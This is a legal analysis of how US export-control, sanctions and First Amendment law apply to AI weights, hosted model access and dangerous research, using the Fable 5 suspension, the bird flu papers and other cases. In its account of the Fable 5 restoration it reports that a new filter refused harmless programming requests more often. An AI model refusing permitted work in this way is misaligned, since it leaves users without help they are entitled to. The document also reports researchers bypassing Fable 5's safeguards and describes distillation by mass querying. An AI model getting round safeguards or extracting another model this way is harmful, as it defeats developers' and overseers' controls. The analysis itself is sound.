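The new exception (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) keeps certain files subject to the EAR even when anyone can download them. The file must be for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism), and must be posted online in a format ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled cutting machine. A written description of the same gun still counts as published, and so does a drawing that someone would have to turn into machine instructions.

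BIS could write an exception for weights like the one for guns, but that alone would not create a licence requirement. It would only keep published weights subject to the EAR, and most of them would be EAR99 items, which can be exported to most countries without a licence. The gun exception works because the Commerce Control List already covers firearm technology. For weights, BIS would also have to restore an entry like ECCN 4E091, this time without the exemption for published models.

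BIS could do both quickly. Congress exempted export controls from the usual requirement to consult the public before making a rule, and from most court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, and the public has until January 2027 to comment. A developer who wanted to challenge a rule on open weights would therefore have to rely mainly on the Constitution or argue that BIS had exceeded its powers.

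The comparison with guns is weaker for function. A ready-to-print file makes one object, and BIS can tell from the file what that object is. A weights file is similarly ready to run, but what it does depends on the user's request. BIS could limit the rule to models above some threshold of danger, but it would then need a reliable test of danger. A training compute threshold such as 10²⁶ operations would be easier to administer, but it would cover many harmless uses and miss a small model designed for one dangerous task.

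The effect on Americans would also be greater. The firearm exception regulates exports, so a website can still offer gun files to Americans inside the country if it keeps foreigners out. An open-weight developer could check citizenship and location, but the release would no longer be open, and each approved downloader would also need to avoid passing the file abroad. In practice, an export rule would stop most domestic publication of the covered models, and a court that considered weights to be speech might review the rule as a restriction on domestic speech.

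A rule on American uploads would not stop foreign laboratories from publishing. BIS could claim authority over their weights by reviving the provision on models trained with American chips. It could then penalise an American site that hosted the weights, but it would have little power over a developer in Beijing who used a Chinese server. The best candidate for a firearm-style rule is therefore a narrow class of specialised models that have few lawful uses and no foreign equivalent.

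### The Berman Amendment and Chinese models

A different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), governs sanctions. It lets the president block transactions with foreign governments, companies and people during a declared emergency. In 1988, Congress added the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using sanctions to prohibit trade in publications and other "informational materials". Congress broadened the amendment in 1994 to cover materials in any format, sent by any means.

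This matters for the proposals to punish Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. If the president used IEEPA to stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3's weights, those Americans could argue that the weights are informational materials from abroad. In 2020, two federal trial judges accepted a similar argument about TikTok, because people used the app to exchange videos and other information, and blocked parts of the first Trump administration's ban. President Biden revoked the ban before an appeals court ruled on it.

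Weights do not closely resemble the examples of informational materials that Congress listed, such as films, photographs and compact discs. A court that considered weights functional software might refuse to treat them as informational materials. The Treasury Department's Iran sanctions rules do not let people use the exemption for informational materials to export software that is subject to the EAR. Published weights are not subject to the EAR, so this restriction does not clearly apply to them.

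The Treasury Department has also limited the exemption to works that already exist at the time of the transaction. Americans can import a finished book from a sanctioned country but may need permission to commission a new one from a sanctioned author. The same rule would protect someone who downloads a finished AI model more than someone who pays a sanctioned laboratory to retrain one. This distinction is close to the proposed line, but it protects the recipient as well as the publisher.

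The Berman Amendment would not prevent BIS from controlling weights under the EAR, because it limits the president's emergency powers and the EAR now rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It also does not bind Congress, which passed the 2024 law on the sale of TikTok without relying on IEEPA.

### Controls before publication

Khawam argued in September 2026 that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". The government has the most influence over a model before anyone can download it, when the developer still needs chips and the weights are still private.

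BIS's November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide substantial computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. That is roughly 760 H100 chips, which would take about a decade to perform the 10²⁶ calculations set as the old threshold for weights. Chinese developers who can't rent more than that abroad would have to train their largest models on chips they already own or can get at home.

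This control could reduce the number of powerful Chinese models available for download without restricting their publication. It raises few First Amendment problems, because it regulates hardware and applies whether or not the developer plans to release the weights. For the same reason, it is a blunt way to prevent misuse. It would hinder a harmless translation model as much as a dangerous one, and it does not affect American open weights or models already online.

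Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power to a customer was not an export, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, and that Congress has not passed it. BIS can reply that the chips themselves are plainly subject to the EAR and that it is only setting conditions on their use. That reply is convincing when a company ships new chips to a data centre, but less so when a foreign operator rents out chips it bought years ago.

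## When does private help or model access count as an export?

Private help can count as an export even if no file crosses a border. Some rules apply even if everything the helper explains is already public. US law restricts Americans who work for foreign weapons programmes, train foreigners to use weapons or provide services to North Korea, but it usually lets them publish the same information for everyone. It is less clear whether a company exports an AI model by letting foreigners use it through a website. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took the position against Anthropic that this is an export, but it withdrew its order before any court ruled on it.

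### Sharing technology inside the United States

Under section 734.13 of the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. It counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Section 734.15 defines a release as exchanging the technology or source code with a foreign person, orally or in writing, or letting them inspect an item in a way that reveals it. If an engineer in Texas explains a controlled chip-making process to a colleague who has only ever been a Chinese citizen, she needs the same licence as she would to send the explanation to China. If the colleague had later become a Canadian citizen, the export would be to Canada.

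Whether an export needs a licence depends on the technology as well as the recipient's country. Most private model weights are classified as EAR99, a category that rarely needs a licence, so a developer can usually share them with its foreign engineers. Nobody needs a licence to discuss a published paper with a foreign student, because the EAR doesn't cover published technology.

The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not a release. These limits were written for blueprints and ordinary software but became central to the dispute over hosted AI models.

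### Help that uses only public information

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what US citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States may do, even when they export nothing. They need a licence to support chemical or biological weapons programmes anywhere, nuclear weapons or missile programmes in certain countries, or the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other states. Support includes shipping goods that the EAR do not otherwise cover and "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of these programmes or intelligence services.

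If an American microbiologist works for a foreign biological weapons programme and teaches its staff entirely from published textbooks, section 744.6 of the EAR covers her work, although the textbooks themselves are outside the EAR. The section would also cover an engineer's work setting up an open-weight model for the programme, even though anyone can download the weights.

Read literally, section 744.6 could cover publication as well as private help. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and a service need only be one that "may" help. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the developer of a very capable open model knows that some foreign weapons programme may benefit from it. Much the same argument would apply to a microbiology textbook. In the ordinary sense of the word, though, publishing something for everyone is not a service to anyone. A court would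 have a constitutional reason to prefer that narrower reading, as the Supreme Court did when it interpreted "service" in *Holder*.

The State Department's arms regulations contain a similar rule about defence services. Under section 120.32, these include helping foreign persons to design, build, repair or use anything on the US Munitions List, as well as training foreign forces. Americans must get the department's approval before providing these services, even if they rely only on information in the public domain (section 124.1).

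Retraining an open model to guide a foreign army's missiles would be a defence service, even if the base model and every engineering paper used were free online. Helping a foreign hospital find faults in its software would not be one, because hospital software is not on the Munitions List.

Prosecutors have applied the rule to computer hacking. In September 2021, three former US intelligence or military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million and accept restrictions on their future work to resolve charges over their work for a company in the United Arab Emirates. Prosecutors said the men had helped develop and operate hacking tools for the Emirati government without the State Department's approval. The case did not go to trial, so it produced no ruling on where general security advice ends and a defence service begins.

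The Ninth Circuit considered the constitutional limits of these controls in *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978). Edler, an American aerospace company, had helped French firms with missile parts after the State Department refused it a licence. The court accepted that controlling arms exports includes controlling the know-how to make arms. To avoid a First Amendment problem, the court read the law as covering only technical data significantly and directly related to listed weapons. If the data also had peaceful uses, prosecutors had to prove that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. The court ordered a new trial because the jury had not received these instructions.

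*Edler* requires knowledge about the recipient, which suits AI well because nearly all technical help with a general-purpose model has peaceful uses. Under this rule, the government could punish an engineer who retrains a model for a foreign missile maker, but not one who gives the same help to a translation company that later changes its business.

These export rules resemble the proposed line between independent publication and coordinated assistance, but they apply only to exports. An American who helps another American build a weapon in the United States has not exported anything, so the criminal laws on material support and weapons instructions have to cover that case.

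### A talk in Pyongyang

Sanctions law can also treat teaching as a service. In April 2019, Virgil Griffith, an American researcher who worked on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, spoke at a conference in Pyongyang, North Korea, about blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments. The State Department had refused him permission to travel there. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to provide services to North Korea in violation of IEEPA, the main sanctions law. They said North Korean officials had approved his topics and that he and others had discussed using the technology to launder money and evade sanctions.

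Griffith's lawyers argued that he had given a general talk based on public information, and that the First Amendment and IEEPA's exemption for informational materials both protected it. In January 2021, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal trial court in Manhattan refused to dismiss the charge. He held that the indictment adequately described a conspiracy to provide services, and that the dispute about what Griffith had actually provided should be resolved at trial.

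Griffith pleaded guilty in September 2021, and in April 2022 Castel sentenced him to 63 months in prison and fined him $100,000. Castel reduced the prison term to 56 months in 2024.

Because Griffith pleaded guilty in *United States v. Griffith*, no jury decided whether his talk went beyond public material, and no appeals court considered his First Amendment defence. The government also had evidence beyond the talk, including his later efforts to arrange a cryptocurrency transfer between North and South Korea. The case shows that a defendant can't count on having the charge dismissed just because the information was public, but it doesn't establish that explaining a public paper to a North Korean audience is always a crime.

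Griffith would have faced much less legal risk if he had posted a written version of the talk on a public website. The exemption for informational materials protects finished works, and a North Korean official could have read the post without Griffith doing anything for that official. Speaking in Pyongyang let him adapt his explanation to the audience and answer its questions. The same kind of tailored help distinguishes a consultant who helps a client run an open model from the developer who published it.

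### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence to export either model or let any foreign person use it. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account.

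The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that a named transaction now needs an export licence. Commerce normally keeps such letters private and uses them when a published rule would take too long. In April 2025, it used one to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. The public learned of this only through Nvidia's report to investors, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge, according to National Law Review. Brian Egan writes in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that earlier letters usually concerned particular foreign customers. He considers the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

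Lutnick cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Neither clearly supports an order this broad:

- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR** lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order also barred Canadians and Germans.
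- **Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50**, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The statute ties this power to technologies that officials have identified through a process that includes public comment. National Law Review reports that nothing about the order ever appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

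The government could answer that people can easily share software access, so restricting only users in China would not keep the models from Chinese intelligence. That might justify strict checks on resellers and anonymous accounts, but it is a weak reason to bar an identified Canadian engineer working at Anthropic's office.

The order covered foreign persons everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) counted green-card holders as foreign persons, but the EAR's definition excludes them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

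The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes routine defensive work and reports that several weaker models, including one from a Chinese developer, could find the same software flaws.

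If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order kept little from foreign intelligence services, because they could use another model. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but other researchers could check it by giving the same task to the models Anthropic named. The government published no comparable evidence for its claim.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives an export lawyer's case for acting first and settling the technical merits later. The argument is that stopping access for a few days prevents a possible loss of sensitive capability, and a mistaken order can be reversed. This is reasonable for a short emergency, but Commerce set no date for a decision, and a company that loses its customers during the suspension may not get them back. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wants a statute with a transparent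 process based on technical facts.

### When access returned

Accounts of the restoration differ partly because some outlets reported it too early. Tech Jack Solutions wrote that Fable 5 had returned around 18 June with nationality checks, then retracted this because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended. Others rounded the same 19 days differently, to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) and to three in National Law Review. The following dates come from Anthropic's notices and the second Commerce letter.

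| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce exempted listed partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls | Commerce lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Available worldwide again | Available to approved US organisations |

Mythos 5 had never had a general release, and it did not get one when the licence requirement ended. Anthropic continued to decide with the government which partners could use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in the letter of 26 June that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models.

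Anthropic trained an additional filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company promised government testers early access to future models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security.

### Does using a hosted model release it?

The two provisions Lutnick cited let Commerce require a licence only for something that is already an export, a re-export from another country or a transfer within one. The order therefore depended on whether someone who receives an answer from a hosted model has obtained the model, or technology it contains.

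The case against calling this a release is strong. The user never sees the weights, source code or architecture. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The pending bill on remote access, which the House passed in January 2026, would also be largely unnecessary if BIS could already control such access, though legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt.

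The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, training its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers to reproduce part of what Fable 5 learned without obtaining the weights. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of distillation. Commerce could argue that mass questioning slowly reveals the technology, much as repeated visits to a factory reveal how it works.

The Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. A determined programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model one. The comparison is persuasive for an ordinary customer who asks a few questions a day, but less so for a company that has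 sent millions of questions in order to copy the model, because extraction is then actually under way. A licence rule limited to bulk extraction would fit the government's argument much better than a ban on every foreign user.

Foreign employees with access to the weights are a simpler case. National Law Review explains that when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still classified the weights of the most advanced closed models as technology under ECCN 4E091, although BIS was not enforcing that entry. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, but he warns that barring foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Barring them also wouldn't affect ordinary customers, since the weights never leave the company's servers.

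Section 744.6 would have given Commerce a firmer basis for a narrower order, because it restricts services even when nothing is exported. Under it, BIS can tell an American company that it needs a licence for specific activities that could support a foreign weapons programme or a listed military intelligence service. BIS could have used it to order Anthropic to refuse particular customers with links to Chinese military intelligence, without deciding whether a chatbot's answer releases the model, but could not easily have used it to bar every foreigner.

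If hosted access is an export, export law is stricter on models whose developers keep control of them than on models whose weights are public. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights online on 9 June, the exclusion for published software would probably have placed them outside the regulations Lutnick relied on. Harvard Law Review suggests that the same exclusion offered Anthropic a "plausible out" for the hosted model. That seems too generous, because customers could use Fable 5 but nobody outside the company could obtain or share the model itself.

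### Could the answers be controlled technology?

Rozenshtein offers another theory, which does not depend on whether the model is released. The EAR define technology so broadly that a model's explanation of how to build a controlled missile component may count as technology. Sending it to a user in Beijing would then be an export, whatever the legal status of the weights. Another article on Just Security argues that current frontier models can probably generate information that the EAR or the arms regulations control.

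The theory is sound for at least some answers. An engineer who emailed the same explanation to Beijing would need a licence, and it would be odd if she could avoid the requirement by having a chatbot write the email. The theory also fits cybersecurity, because the Commerce Control List covers technology for developing "intrusion software", or programs designed to defeat a computer's defences. But that entry exempts information shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, so a lot of ordinary security advice would remain uncontrolled.

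The theory is much harder to apply to the June order. Lutnick required a licence for the two models, not for particular answers, and Mayer Brown notes that he did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop or make. Harvard Law Review adds that the answers did not yet exist when the order took effect. Banning access because someone might later request a controlled answer looks like restricting potential access, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

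Most entries for technology on the Control List also cover only information "required" for a listed item, which the EAR define as the part peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance. A general lesson on rocket flight would not qualify, but the exact settings that let a guidance system reach a controlled level of accuracy might. A model's answer that repeats a published textbook is presumably still published information, but a model may also combine public facts into something nobody has published. Its developer would have trouble telling these two kinds of answer apart across millions of private conversations.

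Under Rozenshtein's theory, the quality of a model's safeguards would matter legally. The government would have little reason to bar foreigners from the rest of the model if its filters reliably stop controlled answers, but could defend a broader suspension as a precaution if they often fail. Rozenshtein regards the adequacy of Fable 5's safeguards as a factual question on which the two sides disagreed. One successful bypass would not settle that question, since Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find some.

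A company could also break the law without knowing it. Criminal punishment under the export statute requires wilfulness, but BIS can impose civil penalties for an export that the exporter did not know was illegal. A company whose hosted service answers a foreign user's question about a controlled radar part might be liable even if no employee ever saw the exchange. BIS could reduce this problem with a rule protecting companies that use reasonable filters and report failures, but it does not appear to have issued one.

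Treating a model's answers as technology has little effect on open weights, because foreign users run the model themselves and the developer does not send them the answers. An American who runs a copy for a foreign client and passes on the controlled answers is in the same position as the engineer with the email. The theory therefore supports rules for hosts and consultants, but does little to settle whether the government may ban the original download.

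### The Legion lawsuit

The only known lawsuit challenging the order came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers. Legion had developers in Canada who used Fable 5. On 23 June, it sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., asking a judge to set the order aside. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. NDTV reports that Legion described the harm as "existential" because competitors would gain ground during the suspension.

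Legion argued that using a model is not an export, so Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. It also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which the president generally cannot block under IEEPA. But Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no equivalent exemption, although the EAR still list IEEPA among their legal authorities. The Treasury Department also limits IEEPA's exemption to works that already exist, and a chatbot writes its answer only after the user asks.

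The larger obstacle was section 4821 of title 50, which exempts decisions under the export statute from the Administrative Procedure Act. Under that Act, a company can normally ask a judge to set aside a federal agency's decision because it is arbitrary, unsupported by the evidence or contrary to law. Legion could not use the Act to argue that Lutnick had given no reasons, or that other models posed the same risk. It could still raise constitutional claims or argue that Commerce had plainly acted outside its powers.

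The second of these arguments rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over allegations of forced labour, and the company sued, arguing that the export statute did not allow listings for human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit, whose decisions bind the court where Legion sued, held that the company had to show a clear violation of the statute and was unlikely to do so. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court also described such claims as a last resort that almost never works.

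Legion's reading of "release" was probably better than the government's, but Legion might still have lost, because a judge could have thought Commerce mistaken without finding the mistake obvious. A First Amendment claim would have avoided the exemption in section 4821, but Legion would have had to persuade the court that access to the model or its answers counts as speech.

Legion dropped its claims within days of the order's withdrawal, before any judge had ruled on these questions (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, later said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). A first voluntary dismissal normally leaves a company free to sue again. If Commerce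 issued a similar order, Legion or another customer would face the same exemption from review, and the government could again end the dispute by withdrawing the order before a ruling.

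## How has the law treated dangerous research?

American law controls dangerous research mainly through laboratory rules and conditions on grants, and seldom forbids publication. In two well-known disputes, over a talk about subway tickets in 2008 and two bird flu papers in 2011, officials caused delays, but no American court upheld a lasting ban. The Netherlands required an export licence before one of the bird flu papers could appear.

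### Experiments, publications and grants

The law treats an experiment as conduct, even if its only purpose is to learn something. A laboratory that wants to work with H5N1 bird flu must register with the federal Select Agent Program, which inspects laboratories and has their staff screened. These rules raise few free speech problems, because possessing a virus is not a form of expression. Breaking into a stranger's computer is also a crime, even if the intruder is a researcher who plans to publish.

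Publishing research results is speech, so the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict it. But researchers who take public money accept conditions on it. An agency can fund vaccine research and refuse to fund work that makes viruses more contagious, and a scientist who objects can look for money elsewhere.

The government can't use a grant to control everything the recipient says. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal AIDS money must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The rule went beyond defining what the money was for and required the groups to profess a belief as their own.

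Courts can also strike down conditions on publishing. In 1991, Stanford University refused a National Institutes of Health (NIH) contract for artificial heart research because it required approval before researchers published preliminary findings. A federal trial judge in Washington held that the clause was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Other judges don't have to follow that decision, and one might be more willing to uphold a similar clause for research on making pathogens.

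Conditions on federal grants would affect AI research in universities more than in the largest AI companies, which train their models with private money.

### Directive 189

The Reagan administration worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology from universities, and responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), the text of the directive, cites a National Academy of Sciences study that found open scientific communication was only a minor source of the leaks.

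The directive says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the government must use classification. Before awarding a grant, an agency must decide whether the work should be classified, and it must review its grants periodically. It may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research, except as federal statutes provide.

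The policy gives researchers notice, so a university that dislikes secrecy can turn down a classified project before work starts. It is much less helpful when an ordinary project unexpectedly produces a dangerous result, since the researchers may have no security clearances and may already have told colleagues what they found.

The exception for statutes is large because export controls rest on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned soon after the directive appeared that it contained a loophole. The Defense Department nevertheless reaffirmed the policy in 2010, in a memo that the Federation of American Scientists found nearly identical to one from 2008. The National Academies have since complained that agencies blur the policy by labelling material "controlled unclassified information", a category between secret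 and public.

Directive 189 is an instruction to federal agencies, and a president can replace it. A university researcher with a federal grant to study dangerous AI capabilities can rely on the directive if an agency tries to stop her paper. An AI company studying its own unreleased model usually can't, because the directive's definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves. But the government can't simply classify the company's findings, because the general classification system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

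### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread from person to person. In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced at a conference in Malta that his team had made a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study flu because ferret airways resemble human ones. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had produced a similar result with a different virus. The NIH had funded both projects.

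Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. The board unanimously advised the authors to publish their general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on 20 December, called these recommendations "non-binding". Neither the board nor NIH claimed the power to stop the journals from publishing.

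The authors reluctantly agreed to wait while officials tried to build a secure system for sharing the full papers with scientists who needed them. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains that by agreeing to limit access, they unexpectedly lost the exemption for openly shared research, so both American and Dutch export controls applied to the unpublished papers. When the board met again, officials needed export licences to let its foreign experts read the manuscripts, and the experts had to return their paper copies.

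Officials then told the board that legal and security obstacles made selective sharing impossible. The board therefore had to choose between full publication and none. According to GBH, this was a major reason the board changed its mind, although its official findings emphasized the science more. The previous February, a World Health Organization meeting had also recommended full publication.

On 29 and 30 March 2012, the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12–6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that the two sides disagreed about what Fouchier's paper would let a reader do:

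- **The majority** thought the paper was not "immediately enabling", because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly deadly to ferrets and able to spread between them through the air. They expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses.
- **The minority** thought the paper would enable misuse in the near term, since the modified virus appeared to be as harmful as the original strain. They doubted that existing surveillance could spot such a virus before it spread, so the benefits would come slowly.

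The majority still wanted to withhold any further information that would enable someone to make a virus with both properties. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012), dated 19 April, set out the government's response to the new advice. The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reported that Collins and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, agreed that the journals should publish both papers in full. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May.

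### A licence to send a manuscript

Fouchier still couldn't send his revised paper to *Science*. European Union rules required a licence to export listed "dual-use" technology, which has both civil and military uses, and the list included highly dangerous H5 flu viruses. The Dutch government decided that emailing the manuscript to a journal in the United States would be an export. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes this as the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export licence to submit a paper. The maximum penalty for sending it without a licence was six years in prison or a €78,000 fine.

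Fouchier told NPR that the Dutch government wanted to act before he submitted the paper to *Science*, because the journal would then have a First Amendment right to publish it. He was probably right about American law. A government also has far more control over its own scientist than over a foreign editor who already has the text.

After a meeting of experts in The Hague, Fouchier applied for the licence under protest. The Dutch government granted it on 27 April 2012. In his letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), the minister said that he had taken the American board's favourable advice into account. *Science* published the paper in June.

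The medical centre went to court anyway, because it wanted a ruling that scientists did not need a licence to publish. It argued that Fouchier's methods were already in the public domain and that his work was basic scientific research, both of which the European rules exempted. On 20 September 2013, a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods by identifying which genetic changes made the virus spread between mammals. It also found that the work was not basic research, because making an airborne virus was a practical goal. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* adds that scientists had no right to decide for themselves whether their research was basic.

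The American exclusion for fundamental research also covers applied work, so Fouchier's paper would probably have qualified in the United States from the start if he had never agreed to withhold his methods.

In the summer of 2015, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the Haarlem judgment, though accounts disagree on the date. Enemark gives 18 June, slides hosted by the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2021), give 22 June, and Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) gives 15 July. They agree that the decision was procedural. Fouchier had asked for a licence and received it, so a court had nothing left to remedy, and the district court should never have heard the case.

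The appeal therefore left no ruling on whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence. The Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, was told in 2015 that the judgment left the export control system in place. Koos van der Bruggen, a researcher who had worked on Dutch biosecurity policy, thought that scientists would still have to apply for licences. He told Arms Control Law that a scientist who wanted a ruling would have to sue before applying or challenge a refusal. He also pointed out that a paper in a journal published inside the EU formally needed no export licence, although anyone in the world could read it within minutes.

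The government had the power to license but no independent body to advise on how to use it. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had asked for a standing committee that researchers could consult, but Erasmus Magazine's *No advisory committee for ‘dangerous’ research* reports that the government refused.

### What American policy became

On 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the papers, the White House issued a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research that others could directly misuse to do serious harm (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The policy directed funding agencies to look for such projects among the work they supported, rather than wait until a journal had a finished paper. If an agency could not reduce the risks enough by other means, it could ask for voluntary redactions, classify the work, or withhold funding. The policy followed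 Directive 189 closely and added no general power to ban a paper.

Later administrations changed the conditions on funding several times. In October 2014, the Obama administration paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The first Trump administration ended the pause in December 2017 and required special review of some projects instead. In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

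In an executive order of 5 May 2025, President Trump directed agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or contagious, until a new policy was ready. The 120-day deadline for that policy passed in September 2025, and no final version appears to have been issued by early 2026. The order also allows agencies to bar institutions that break the rules from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

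The same order asked officials for a strategy on dangerous research that receives no federal funding, including a proposal for legislation if they lacked the authority they needed. A private laboratory without federal funding still has to obey the rules on listed pathogens and biological weapons, but an agency can't discipline it by withdrawing grants. Frontier AI developers are mostly in this position.

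### Three students and a subway ticket

The law on dangerous computer research developed differently, because researchers can often work with a laptop and no grant. In August 2008, Zack Anderson, R.J. Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), planned to speak at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. They had found ways to defeat the ticket system of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's subway. The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the students could reprogram a paper ticket to hold up to $655.36.

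The MBTA sued, and on 9 August, the day before the talk, Judge Douglas Woodlock temporarily barred the students from giving others any "program, information, software code, or command" that would materially help them attack the fare system. According to the Digital Media Law Project, he thought the talk itself would count as transmitting a program under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and that the students would be aiding and abetting if someone in the audience used the information to avoid fares.

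That reasoning would have frightened most security researchers. Under the proposed line, a lecture to hundreds of strangers is independent publication, and the students knew of no particular listener who planned to steal rides. Under the Supreme Court's much later decisions in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, a general awareness that some listener might do so would be a weak basis for treating the students as accomplices.

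Judge George O'Toole heard the case on 19 August. He refused the MBTA's request for a five-month injunction and dissolved Woodlock's order. The hacking law punishes someone who sends a program or command that damages a computer, and the MBTA had argued that speaking to people at a conference counted as sending one. O'Toole disagreed, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's account in Internet News' *Boston Transit hacking trio free to talk* (2008). Another reason, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot's *MIT Students' Gag Order Lifted* (2008), was that the MBTA had not shown that the students caused at least $5,000 in damage.

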